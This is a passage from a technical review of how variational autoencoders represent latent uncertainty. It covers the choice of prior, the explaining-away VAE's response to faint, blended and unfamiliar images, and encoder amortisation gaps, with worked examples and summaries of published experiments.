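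Reconstruction and the KL term both improved, which Stirn and colleagues attribute to sharper posteriors. If they are right, part of the posterior width in an ordinary VampPrior model helps the prior cover the latent space and has nothing to do with the image. Tomczak and Welling had already noted that the coupling between prior and encoder pushes the encoder towards high variance, though they saw this as an advantage.

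Some mixture priors are designed to find clusters. *The VampPrior Mixture Model* (Stirn and colleagues, 2024) combines the VampPrior with a Bayesian mixture of Gaussians, using a Dirichlet process prior on the mixture weights to favour a small number of active components. On toy data with three clusters, the model used three of the 40 available components, whereas versions with equal weights used all 40. Adding the prior to scVI, a VAE for gene activity in single cells, raised the likelihood on five of six datasets. These results are good reasons to prefer a learned prior, but a higher likelihood does not show whether a 95% latent interval has the right coverage.

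### Heavy-tailed priors

For an unusual input, the prior's tails matter more than its centre. The slope of the prior's log density measures how strongly it pulls a latent value z toward zero. For a standard normal prior, the slope is −z, so the pull keeps growing with distance. A Cauchy prior has much heavier tails, and its slope is −2z/(1 + z²), so the pull weakens far from zero.

Take w = 2, σ² = 1 and x = 20 again. The likelihood alone puts z at 10, with variance 0.25.

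| Prior | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 8 | 0.20 | 7.12 to 8.88 |
| Cauchy | 9.95 | 0.25 | 8.97 to 10.93 |

Replacing the prior moves the posterior mean by more than four posterior widths, so the two intervals don't overlap. The width rises by only 12%, from 0.447 to 0.501. For an ordinary observation such as x = 2, the mean is about 0.8 under either prior.

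Statisticians have long studied this behaviour. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, argue that Bayes' theorem automatically discards a heavy-tailed prior when it is irrelevant to the case. They call the usual light-tailed priors "dogmatic" because these keep their influence even when they are irrelevant. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review formal proofs for a range of models but say that the results fall far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use, so they surely do not cover a neural-network decoder.

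Discarding the prior also means relying entirely on the decoder. In the earlier example, where the slope drops beyond z = 3, both intervals miss the true value of about 17.

The width responds more strongly if the prior and the noise share a tail. Suppose z and x follow a joint Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same slope and relative scales as before. The posterior's scale, the counterpart of its width, is then

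0.447 × √( (3 + x²/5) / 4 )

This is 0.44 at x = 2 and 2.04 at x = 20. An extreme x is evidence that the whole data point has a large scale, which makes z more uncertain too.

In *t³-Variational Autoencoder*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023) use Student's t distributions for the prior, the encoder and the decoder. Their model was better at generating low-density regions of heavy-tailed synthetic data, and it outperformed other models on photographs of faces. In *Variational auto-encoders with Student's t-prior*, Abiri and Ohlsson (2020) learned the thickness of the prior's tails from the data and reconstructed Fashion-MNIST images better than with a Gaussian prior. Both papers evaluate the models by the images they produce. Someone would have to measure a trained encoder's widths to find out whether they grow as in the joint example.

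### Sparse priors

A sparse prior assumes that most latent variables play no part in any given image. The spike-and-slab prior draws each latent variable from a standard normal with probability ρ and otherwise sets it to exactly zero. The encoder outputs a probability ω that the variable is active, along with μ and σ for the case in which it is. The KL term for one variable becomes

(ω/2)(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) + ω log(ω/ρ) + (1 − ω) log( (1 − ω)/(1 − ρ) )

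With ρ = 0.05, a variable that is certainly active, with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, adds the usual 2.13 nats to the KL divergence, plus another 3.00 for being active. A variable about which the image carries no information keeps ω = 0.05, so its standard deviation is √0.05 = 0.22. Under a standard normal prior it would be 1, so average standard deviations from the two kinds of model are not comparable.

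In *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*, Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026) tested such a prior on damaged images. Their model, vsPAIR, has an ordinary VAE for the damaged image, a sparse VAE for the clean one, and a learned map from the first latent distribution to the second. In one experiment they deleted ten 5-by-5 patches from each MNIST digit, without marking where. They then drew 30 latent samples per test image, decoded them and measured how much each pixel varied.

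The variance was about five times as high in the deleted regions as elsewhere, but sparsity wasn't the cause. Solomon and colleagues also trained a paired model without sparsity and a sparse model without pairing, and the median ratios for all three models were between 5.2 and 5.5. Every test image had a ratio above 1.

The variance ranged from about 0.005 to 0.03, while the squared error of the averaged reconstruction went up to 0.16. For well-calibrated samples, the two should be about equal on average. Solomon and colleagues conclude that the variance estimates were about ten times too small, although images with higher variance did tend to have larger errors (correlations of 0.55 to 0.67).

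They also looked for single latent variables that mainly control the deleted regions. Changing the most selective variable altered those regions about 14 times as much as the rest of the image in vsPAIR, 15 times in the paired model without sparsity, and 6.5 times in the sparse model without pairing. Pairing seems to account for most of this selectivity. Sparsity may have concentrated the effect in fewer variables, since the change in the deleted regions was about 30% larger in vsPAIR than in the other paired model.

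In another experiment, on reconstructing CT scans from X-ray measurements, the latent widths barely changed with the input. Across test scans, the latent means had an average standard deviation of 0.178, compared with 0.009 for σ and 0.008 for ω. Solomon and colleagues suspect that this is because they simplified an earlier sparse VAE, and say that vsPAIR does not aim for uncertainty calibrated to the posterior. Its variance maps can indicate where a reconstruction is doubtful, but they should not be turned into 95% intervals.

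### Spherical latent spaces

With many latent variables, a standard normal prior produces almost no draws near the origin, where its density is highest, unlike the familiar one-dimensional bell curve. In 256 dimensions, nearly all draws lie at a distance of about √256 = 16 from the origin, give or take 0.7. Nearly all are also close to perpendicular to any given fixed direction, typically within about 4 degrees.

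Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates*, argue that this makes anomalies hard to detect, because the codes of normal images are spread thinly over a very large surface. They express each code as a radius and a set of angles, and train the model to push all the angles towards one pole, so that the codes of normal images cluster tightly. The anomaly score of a new image is the average distance from its encoder mean to the three nearest training means.

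Ascarate and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The one-angle variant in the table compresses only the first angle. They equate this with using a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a common choice for spheres.

| Anomalies | Standard VAE | One angle compressed | All angles compressed |
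|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual terrain, Mars Rover images | 0.664 | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| Odd galaxies, Galaxy Zoo | 0.741 | 0.773 | 0.789 |

On the galaxies, however, the full method was slightly worse on another measure. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, it let through 80% of the anomalies, compared with 77% for the standard VAE and 72% for an ordinary autoencoder.

The gains were larger when the model also had class labels for the normal images. With CIFAR-10 images as normal and CIFAR-100 images as anomalies, the method missed 23% of anomalies, while the best published method in the comparison missed 50%. The AUROC was about the same for both (0.895 and 0.898). On a harder test with closely related ImageNet classes, such as tench against goldfish, the AUROC was only 0.683.

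The score uses the encoder's means and ignores σ, so these results show where the encoder places unfamiliar images in latent space, but not whether it gives them wider posteriors. The method also replaces the usual KL term with penalties on the batch averages and spreads of the angles and radii, including those of the σ vector. The main reason to read σ as a posterior width is that it is trained with the ELBO, which is no longer the case here.

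### Gaussian-process priors

All of these priors treat images as independent draws. A Gaussian-process (GP) prior instead links the latent values of different images through something already known about each one, such as the time of a video frame or the angle of a camera. Any set of latent values then has a joint Gaussian distribution, and a function called the kernel gives the covariance between each pair. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

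k(d) = exp( −d² / (2ℓ²) )

Here d is the distance between two images in time or angle, and the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. Each latent variable usually has its own GP.

Suppose we have one noisy observation y of a latent variable at time 0, with noise variance 0.1, and want its value at distance d. The variance of y is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, the prior variance of the unknown value is 1, and their covariance is k(d). The rule for conditioning one Gaussian variable on another gives

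posterior mean = k(d) y / 1.1

posterior variance = 1 − k(d)² / 1.1

The table gives the posterior variance for two length-scales of the RBF kernel and for two other kernels. The Cauchy kernel, 1/(1 + d²/ℓ²) in its simplest form, decays more slowly than the RBF kernel at long distances. The periodic kernel assumes that the latent variable repeats every three units.

| Distance | RBF, ℓ = 1 | RBF, ℓ = 3 | Cauchy, ℓ = 1 | Periodic, period 3, ℓ = 1 |
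|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Of the priors discussed here, only those with RBF and Cauchy kernels guarantee that the variance rises with distance from the observed data. But the size of the increase depends on the kernel and its length-scale. At distance 3, a single observation can leave a variance of 1.00, 0.67 or 0.09. The periodic kernel would suit an object on a turntable, but it would be badly overconfident for a patient whose condition is steadily getting worse.

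The observed value y affects the mean but not the variance, just as x did in the linear model. The RBF and Cauchy variances also level off at the prior variance, so the 95% interval stays at −1.96 to 1.96 far from the data. If the latent variable has drifted to 5, the interval does not contain it.

#### Two routes into the latent space

*Gaussian Process Prior Variational Autoencoders* (Casale, Dalca and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that predicts how an object would look from a new viewpoint. The prior covariance between two images' latent values is the product of a kernel over objects and a kernel over views, so a training image informs a prediction only if both its object and its view are similar to the ones being predicted. The model encodes the training images, uses the Gaussian process to predict the latent values for the new combination of object and view, and decodes the result.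 It outperformed conditional VAEs, which receive the object and view as extra inputs, on two image datasets. The test combinations were new, but each object and each view had appeared in training.

Casale and colleagues used a standard VAE encoder, which outputs a separate Gaussian for each image and doesn't receive the object or view. The variance therefore grows with distance only in predictions made from the time or angle alone. The σ that the encoder outputs for an unfamiliar image isn't guaranteed to grow in this way.

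In *Gaussian Process Prior Variational Autoencoder for Endoscopic Videos*, De Boi, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a variational autoencoder with a Gaussian process (GP) prior on nine videos of an artificial colon, using a Cauchy kernel over frame numbers. In one test, they held out 20% of the frames at random, plus a gap of 10 consecutive frames. The GP uncertainty tended to be low for isolated missing frames and to rise inside the gap, especially far from its edges.

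However, the uncertainty did not track the reconstruction error. De Boi and colleagues increased the share of held-out frames from 10% to 60%. At 60%, the error was clearly higher in most configurations, but the uncertainty rose in only some and stayed level or fell in others. They explain that the uncertainty depends mainly on when the missing frames occur and on the learned kernel, not directly on how well the decoder reproduces those frames.

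Their length-scale was learned, but only within limits of 1 to 30 frames. The posterior variance can still vary widely within these limits. In the middle of a 10-frame gap, for example, the nearest observed frame is five frames away. With the simplest Cauchy kernel, a noise variance of 0.1 and conditioning on only that frame, the posterior variance would be 1.00 at a length-scale of 1 and 0.14 at a length-scale of 30.

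#### When data can inform the kernel

*Stability Enhanced Gaussian Process Variational Autoencoders* (2026) describes the choice of mean and covariance functions as a modelling bias or an opportunity to encode prior knowledge. Away from the data, the posterior width reflects an assumption built into the kernel, and the training set determines whether that assumption has any empirical support.

Training normally learns the length-scale by maximising the ELBO, which includes a GP prior term that measures how well the kernel fits the latent values. A single observation gives no information about the length-scale, because its variance under the prior is 1.1 whatever the length-scale. Two observations at distance 3 give a little. If their values are 1.5 and 1.4, they are 2.3 times as probable under an RBF length-scale of 3 as under a length-scale of 1. Many such pairs could determine the length-scale,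 provided the limits on its value are wide enough.

The data are most informative about gaps inside the range they cover. With a long video, one can delete stretches as long as the real gap, predict the missing latent values, and count how often the predicted intervals contain the encoder's values for the deleted frames. This tests the kernel at the relevant distance, although it assumes the encoder's values are correct.

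Predicting beyond the range of the training data requires a further assumption. Suppose the training digits have slants between −45 and 45 degrees and we want to predict the latent values at 80 degrees, 35 degrees past the edge. The training set contains many pairs of digits whose slants differ by 35 degrees, so we can estimate how much the latent values change over that distance within the range, but we have to assume that they change at the same rate between 45 and 80 degrees.

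## Whether latent uncertainty rises for blurred, ambiguous and unfamiliar images

Lowering a photograph's contrast removes information until only uniform grey is left, so an encoder's posterior should widen as contrast falls. *Uncertainty in latent representations of variational autoencoders optimized for visual tasks* (Catoni, Martos and colleagues, 2024) examines this case first, then blurred, blended and unfamiliar images. The latest version of the paper, dated 30 March 2026, is titled *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*.

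### The contrast test

Catoni and colleagues set four requirements for how the posterior should depend on image contrast. At zero contrast the image carries no information, so the posterior should equal the prior. As contrast rises, the posterior means should move away from the prior mean, the means for different images should spread apart, and the posterior variance should fall.

In a VAE with 1,800 latent variables and a Laplace prior, trained on 40-by-40 greyscale patches of natural scenes, the posterior means met the requirements but the variance did not. The variance didn't fall as contrast rose, or approach the prior variance as contrast went to zero. Collapsed latent variables can't explain this, because the averages included only variables that contributed to the reconstructions.

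This behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake in inference. In the one-pixel linear model, a blank observation x = 0 gives a posterior with mean 0 and the usual width of 0.447, because a blank image is strong evidence under that model that z is close to zero. A grey patch is uninformative only if something else could have made it grey, such as fog in front of a textured wall. Bayes' rule therefore implies the first requirement only for models that include such a cause. Catoni and colleagues also attribute the behaviour to the model's assumptions, which don't match the strong nonlinear dependencies between the features of natural images.

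A control experiment supports this diagnosis. An importance-weighted autoencoder draws several latent samples per image and weights them by how well they explain it, which allows a more flexible posterior. With 5, 10 or 50 samples, the posterior variance was still wrong for low-contrast patches. If the generative model has no variable for contrast, we wouldn't expect better inference to help.

### A latent variable that scales the whole image

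The explaining-away VAE (EA-VAE) adds such a variable, a single positive latent s that the encoder infers along with z. It multiplies the decoder's output, so f(z) becomes s·f(z). In the model of natural patches, s replaces one of the 1,800 existing latent variables. When a patch fades, the model can lower s and leave z unchanged, so s "explains away" a change that would otherwise affect many latent variables.

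The idea comes from the Gaussian scale mixture, an older model of image patches in which one contrast variable multiplies a weighted sum of features. Echeveste, Hennequin and Lengyel (2017), in *Asymptotic scaling properties of the posterior mean and variance*, give its posterior. For a known s and a standard normal prior on z, it differs from the linear Gaussian result only by a factor of s²:

posterior covariance = (I + s²W'W/σ²)⁻¹

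In the one-pixel example, the width is now 1 at s = 0, 0.71 at s = 0.5, 0.45 at s = 1 and 0.24 at s = 2. The posterior equals the prior at zero contrast and narrows as contrast rises, as required.

The trained EA-VAE's posterior variance also fell as contrast rose in natural patches. For patches whose contrast was below the assumed pixel noise, the encoder set s near zero and the variance levelled off at the prior variance. Catoni and colleagues found the same pattern with three different distributions for s.

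### Corrupted, blended and unfamiliar images

The other main experiments used MNIST and ChestMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. Both datasets have standardised contrast, so the models trained on them had little opportunity to learn about it directly. "Width" here means the posterior standard deviation averaged over the latent variables in z.

To create an uninformative input, Catoni and colleagues averaged all the images in each dataset pixel by pixel. The average digit is an unrecognisable blur. The standard VAE gave it a width of 0.17, which is typical of real digits, 49% of which had a larger width. The EA-VAE gave it a width of 0.36, which only about one in 10,000 real digits exceeded, though this is still far below the prior's width of 1. The two models differed less on X-rays, where the average image still looks like an X-ray. In the standard VAE, 33% of real X-rays had a larger width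 than the average image, compared with 12% in the EA-VAE.

They then corrupted the X-rays, either by blurring them with a Gaussian filter or by adding pixel noise and rescaling the result to the original intensity range. The EA-VAE's average width rose as the images deteriorated. The standard VAE's width stayed low and almost constant, even when the original X-ray was no longer recognisable.

To produce ambiguous images, Catoni and colleagues first made a representative picture of each digit by averaging the latent codes of its test images and decoding the average. They then blended these pictures pixel by pixel for all 45 pairs of digits. The width should be greatest near the middle of each blend, where the image could be either digit. They fitted a quadratic curve to the widths along each blend. The curve had a central maximum for 14 of the 45 pairs with the standard VAE and for 44 with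 the EA-VAE.

Finally, they tested the MNIST models on four kinds of unfamiliar image: digits with shuffled pixels, clothing from FashionMNIST, chest X-rays and natural scenes. The standard VAE often reconstructed these as digits. The EA-VAE produced blurry reconstructions, and its latent widths were consistently larger than for real digits and much closer to the prior's.

Catoni and colleagues repeated the MNIST tests of average, blended and unfamiliar images on a VAE with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units in the encoder and combines the results of many passes. Its widths behaved like those of the standard VAE at both dropout rates they tried, 0.2 and 0.5. The decoder was kept fixed, so the experiment does not test uncertainty about the decoder's weights.

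### Why an unfamiliar image gets a small s

A low s for a faint image is unsurprising, but the shuffled digits weren't faint. Catoni and colleagues explain this case with a linear decoder, x = sWz + noise, a standard normal prior on z and another on log s. They also assume that the encoder's uncertainty about s is negligible. Let v_j be the squared length of column j of W, which measures how strongly latent variable j affects the pixels. Minimising the training loss over the posterior variances gives

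variance of z_j = 1 / (1 + s²v_j/σ²)

As s goes to zero, every variance returns to the prior value of 1. To find s, hold the reconstruction fixed. A smaller s then requires larger latent means, which the prior on z penalises. A larger s turns the random spread of latent samples into larger pixel errors. The prior on log s favours s = 1. When s is large enough for the image to dominate the noise, balancing the three gives

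s²(D + log s) = c ‖x‖² cos²(x, x̂)

Here D is the number of latent variables in z, ‖x‖² is the sum of squared pixel values, which measures contrast, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The factor c depends on W and the direction of x̂. The cosine is 1 if the decoder can reproduce the image exactly and 0 if it can't reproduce any of it. An image far from any image the decoder can produce therefore gets a small s, and the posteriors of the other latent variables widen towards the prior.

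The approximation is poor for small s, the case of interest, but the full condition is easy to solve numerically. The table lists solutions for an invented decoder with five latent variables, perpendicular columns, v_j = 4 and σ² = 1. A contrast of 1 is typical of the training data.

| Image | Contrast | Cosine | s | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Familiar but faint | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
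| Partly reproducible | 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Not reproducible at all | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Partly reproducible, high contrast | 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The second and third images get the same posterior width, because ‖x‖ times the cosine is the length of x̂. Only the part of the image that the decoder can reproduce affects s and the widths. This is also true of the exact posterior in this model, so a better encoder would not change it. The last image is unfamiliar, but it gets the same width as a familiar one because its high contrast compensates for the poor match. Catoni and colleagues prevented this problem by rescaling the intensities of the unfamiliar datasets to match the training data. Without such a step, a high-contrast unfamiliar image could get a narrow posterior.

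The derivation also assumes that the encoder finds the best posterior for the given image, but training optimises the encoder only on training images. Catoni and colleagues argue that when s = 0, the reconstruction no longer depends on z, so training only pulls z's posterior towards the prior. This could teach the encoder how to handle faint natural patches, since the training set contains them. MNIST contains no faint digits, so the wide posteriors for unfamiliar images must come from the encoder generalising beyond its training data.

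### How much of the benefit depends on contrast

The shuffled digits are the best evidence that the EA-VAE responds to more than contrast. Shuffling moves the pixels but keeps their values, so the contrast of the whole image is unchanged, yet the width still rose.

The blending results are harder to interpret because blending two digits equally makes a pixel mid-grey if it is white in only one of them. In the MNIST models, s multiplies the decoder's output before a sigmoid turns it into a probability, so s = 0 gives every pixel a probability of 0.5. Mid-grey pixels therefore favour a small s whether or not the image is ambiguous. A crisp character that could be a 4 or a 9 might still get a large s and a narrow posterior. Restoring the blends to full contrast, or comparing them with single digits that have the same amount of grey, would separate the effect of ambiguity from that of grey pixels.

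Corruption also makes the original image fainter. If an X-ray has intensities between 0 and 1, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 and rescaling to the original range shrinks the X-ray's own contrast to roughly a seventh. The posterior should widen here because information has been lost, but such widening doesn't show that the posterior would also widen if an opaque object hid half of the lung.

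Another limitation of a single s is that, in the linear model, it widens all the posteriors together, so it can't represent the uncertainty in an image where a digit's slant is clear but its loop is hidden. A nonlinear decoder is more flexible because its slopes also vary with z.

The results on unfamiliar images depended on the training set. EA-VAEs trained on X-rays gave wider posteriors to natural scenes, but for digits and clothing they did no better than standard VAEs, and neither model's widths approached the prior. The reconstructions of these images did not turn into X-rays, so the decoder may have been able to reproduce part of them, in which case the linear result would imply a fairly large s. When the models were trained on natural patches, both kinds of VAE gave widths with a single peak for unfamiliar datasets, but with two peaks for natural patches, one for high-contrast and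 one for low-contrast images. Catoni and colleagues suggest that the differences between training sets reflect how rich the learned features are. If so, the EA-VAE may be least useful when trained on very varied images, because it can then reproduce more of what it has never seen.

The evidence from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is weaker. Catoni and colleagues trained ten VAEs and ten EA-VAEs on the class "Ball Player", using features from Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, instead of the photographs themselves. They measured widths for five other classes and used t-tests to compare each class's widths with those for ball players. They then compared the models by the p-values of these tests.

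| Test class | Result |
|---|---|
| Desk, wall clock, bookcase | EA-VAE separated them from ball players more significantly |
| Groom | Standard VAE separated them more significantly |
| Scuba diver | Both models gave very large widths, above those for the objects |

Catoni and colleagues treat the result for grooms as favouring the EA-VAE, because grooms and ball players are both people. For the same reason, they had expected scuba divers to look similar to ball players, and they attributed the opposite result to the underwater colours and shapes. The experiment gives little support to either model, because it used only five classes and the expectations partly failed. It also shows that a standard VAE's posterior can widen for unfamiliar inputs, at least when the inputs are features from a trained classifier.

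A different remedy makes the width depend on distance from the training codes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) describes an autoencoder whose latent layer contains Gaussian processes, each summarised by a set of reference points. The code for a familiar digit 0 lay near these points and the predicted variance was low, while the code for an unfamiliar 7 lay far from them and the variance rose towards its prior value. The reconstruction error was also about five times as high for the 7 (0.074 against 0.015). This method doesn't rely on contrast, but it works only if the encoder places unfamiliar images far from familiar ones, and telling a 7 from a 0 is an easy test of that.

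### Why a wider posterior is not necessarily calibrated

Catoni and colleagues also tested whether the wider posteriors affect later decisions. They trained small neural networks to classify digits from samples of z, drawn from a VAE's posterior for one network and an EA-VAE's for the other. They measured the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is highest when all ten digits are equally likely. Entropy was higher with the EA-VAE than with the VAE for blended digits (p < 10⁻¹⁵), chest X-rays and shuffled digits.

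That is the right direction for an X-ray, which is not a digit. But spreading out the samples of z tends to raise the entropy whether or not the extra spread is the right size. Similarly, a width of 0.36 for the average digit is more sensible than 0.17, but the experiment doesn't show whether the correct value is 0.36 or 0.9.

The absolute widths also depend on the KL weight, as in any β-VAE. This weight was 4 for the MNIST models and 1 for the ChestMNIST models. With a fixed decoder and well-determined latent variables, raising the weight from 1 to 4 roughly doubles every width.

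The Gaussian scale mixture suggests one reason why EA-VAE intervals might be too narrow. Doubling s and halving z leaves the image unchanged in a linear model, so uncertainty about s creates uncertainty about z. The full posterior variance has two parts: the average variance of z for a known s, and the variance of z's posterior mean as s varies. Echeveste and colleagues show that when there are more pixels than latent variables, the first part vanishes at high contrast but the second does not. It tends to

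(posterior mean)² / (2R − n)

where R is the rank of the signal covariance and n is the exponent of the power-law prior on contrast. With R = 25 and n = 4, a latent variable with posterior mean 2 keeps a variance of 4/46 = 0.087, or a width of 0.29, however strong the contrast. The EA-VAE encoder treats z and s as independent, so it can't represent this link between them, and its widths may leave out most of the second part.

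In *ELVAE*, Wang (2026) had the encoder output a distribution over the mean and variance of each latent variable, which separates uncertainty about the code's location from the spread around it. Wang then shifted each code at random, in proportion to its location uncertainty, and recorded how often a fixed classifier changed its label for the decoded image. The label changed 1.98 times as often for high-uncertainty digits as for low-uncertainty ones, and 1.66 times as often for clothing. Part of the difference arose because more uncertain codes were shifted further. When controls removed the link between uncertainty and shift size, the ratios fell to 1.33 for digits and 1.16 for clothing. Wang concludes that the measure ranks images by their sensitivity to such shifts but is not a general score of reconstruction quality.

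How much people disagree about an image's label can serve as an outside measure of its ambiguity. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024), a thesis, used CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each photograph. The thesis studied an encoder that was trained to compare images and was not a VAE. The encoder's latent uncertainty correlated with how much people disagreed about the label, and with how much of the image had been cropped away. Comparing an EA-VAE's latent uncertainty with the same human disagreement would show whether it responds to ambiguity in photographs of normal contrast.

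## Encoder errors on inputs unlike the training data

An encoder can output the wrong width even when the prior and the decoder are right. Amortised inference uses one network for all images instead of a separate optimisation for each. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) describes this as regression, in which the encoder learns to predict the result of that optimisation from the image. The encoder is fitted only to the training images, so its predictions for other inputs can be poor.

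### The approximation and amortisation gaps

Take a fixed decoder and an image x. Let q be the encoder's output, and let q* be the distribution with the highest ELBO in the encoder's family, which usually consists of Gaussians with independent latent variables. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the encoder's error into two parts:

approximation gap = log p(x) − ELBO(q*) = KL( q* ‖ p(z|x) )

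amortisation gap = ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q) = KL( q ‖ p(z|x) ) − KL( q* ‖ p(z|x) )

The approximation gap and the amortisation gap add up to KL( q ‖ p(z|x) ), the difference between the log-likelihood and the ELBO. The approximation gap arises because the variational family can't match the exact posterior, for example because of its independence assumption. The amortisation gap arises because the encoder outputs a member of the family other than the best one. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) splits the amortisation gap into a part due to the encoder's limited capacity and a part due to unfinished optimisation.

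In the one-pixel model with w = 2 and σ² = 1, the exact posterior is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.447, so the approximation gap is zero. If the encoder outputs the right mean but half the correct standard deviation, the amortisation gap is 0.32 nats, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true z only 67% of the time. If it outputs twice the correct standard deviation, the gap is 0.81 nats and coverage is above 99.9%. The ELBO therefore penalises an overconfident encoder less than one that is underconfident by the same factor, and an interval can have poor coverage even when the gap is only a third of a nat.

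### Measurements on training images

Cremer and colleagues trained VAEs with 50 latent variables on three datasets. One contained photographs from CIFAR-10, with each colour channel reduced to one bit per pixel. They found q* by optimising a separate mean and variance for each image, starting from the prior. They estimated log p(x) with two sampling methods and took the higher value.

The last column below gives the coverage implied by the amortisation gap if q* and the encoder's means are correct and all 50 widths are too small by the same factor.

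| Dataset | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortisation gap (nats) | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 84% |
| 3-bit CIFAR | 14.75 | 37.47 | 44% |

In a real encoder, some of the error will be in the means, and a few latent variables may account for most of it. Still, the amortisation gap was large for photographs, even though they came from the training set.

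A larger encoder reduced the gap on Fashion-MNIST from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. In another experiment, Cremer and colleagues kept an MNIST decoder fixed and trained a new encoder with no hidden layers. Its amortisation gap was 43 nats, while the approximation gap was only 1.9.

The approximation gap is small partly because the decoder adapts to the family of distributions the encoder can output. The gap on MNIST was 3.90 nats when the decoder had no hidden layers and 1.63 nats when it had four. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) argues that this adaptation limits the decoder, because it has to produce posteriors that an encoder with a restricted family can match.

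In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) compared a VAE's encoder with a known posterior. They generated data with two latent variables and three observed values, and gave the VAE the true decoder. The encoder's means lay 1.44 posterior standard deviations from the posterior's peak. If an error of that size fell entirely on one latent variable, a 95% interval of the correct width would contain the true value about 70% of the time.

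The proposed remedy, a second network that adjusts the encoder's weights for each input, reduced the distance to 0.56. But the original encoder had only two hidden units, and an ordinary encoder with about 116 parameters reached a similar ELBO to the 68-parameter system. On held-out MNIST digits, the method raised the ELBO by 0.74 nats, but the decoder also continued to train, so better inference may not explain all of that gain.

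### Held-out images

Cremer and colleagues also found that the approximation gap was about the same on training and validation images from Fashion-MNIST, but that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. A model with a larger encoder and one with a more flexible posterior family reached similar log-likelihoods on the validation images, but the model with the larger encoder had a much lower ELBO because its encoder had overfitted to the training images.

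Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, gave this problem its own definition. They assume an encoder powerful enough to output q* for every training image, and average its remaining error over new images from the same source:

generalisation gap = E_x[ ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q) ]

In one experiment, a VAE was trained on black-and-white MNIST digits for 1,000 epochs, and its ELBO on test digits got worse as training went on. Freezing the decoder and retraining the encoder on the test digits removed almost all of the deterioration, so most of the overfitting was in the encoder.

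Retraining on test data isn't practical in most applications, so Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder on equal parts real images and images generated by the decoder, which can supply unlimited new examples. The test ELBO improved by about 7 nats per image on black-and-white MNIST and 43 on CIFAR-10. The decoder was unchanged, so log p(x) stayed the same, and these gains are reductions in the divergence of the encoder's distribution from the exact posterior.

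Shu and colleagues instead smoothed the encoder by adding noise to its inputs during training. With noise on half of the inference term, the total gap on test images fell from 8.5 to 6.3 nats on MNIST and from 28.9 to 23.4 on a set of object silhouettes. On OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters, the gap rose slightly, from 12.0 to 12.6.

Neither method trains the encoder on a photograph of a shoe. The generated images resemble the training digits to the extent that the decoder is accurate. Smoothing can even rule out a wide posterior for the shoe. Shu and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, an ideal encoder trained with noise added to all its inputs will produce a weighted average of the training posteriors' natural parameters. The weights depend on how close the new input is to each training image. For independent Gaussians, these parameters include the precision of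 each latent variable, so if a variable's width lies between 0.1 and 0.3 for every training digit, it must also lie in that range for the shoe.

A smaller amortisation gap on familiar data doesn't guarantee a smaller one elsewhere. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested this on sparse autoencoders, which also use a network to infer hidden variables but don't output posterior distributions. Adding an encoder layer with 256 units made the inferred variables nearly perfect on familiar data. When the data came from a combination of variables that was missing from the training set, the encoder assigned every data point to variables it had learned from the training data, which was completely wrong.

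### The log-variance far from the data

Encoders usually output the logarithm of the variance, which keeps the variance positive. This makes linear extrapolation risky. Like a ReLU decoder, a ReLU encoder consists of finitely many linear pieces, each covering one region of its input space. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that if we keep scaling up an input, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From that point on, with t the distance travelled along the ray,

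log σ²(t) = a + bt

σ²(t) = exp(a) · exp(bt)

Here σ² is the encoder's variance for one latent variable, and a and b are constants for that direction. Suppose the variance is 0.2 where the final region begins. Ten units farther in that direction, the variance is 0.0013 if b = −0.5 and about 30 if b = +0.5. If the encoder's mean is still correct and the exact posterior still has a variance of 0.2, the encoder's 95% interval contains only 13% of the exact posterior's probability when b = −0.5, and is about twelve times too wide when b = +0.5.

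No term in the ELBO directly constrains the slope outside the training data. Training determines b indirectly, by fitting the network's weights to the training images. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) observes that ordinary ReLU networks typically continue the trend at the edge of the training data. If the most slanted training digits have narrower posteriors than upright ones, the encoder may give still narrower posteriors to digits with more extreme slants, even if their latent values are no easier to infer.

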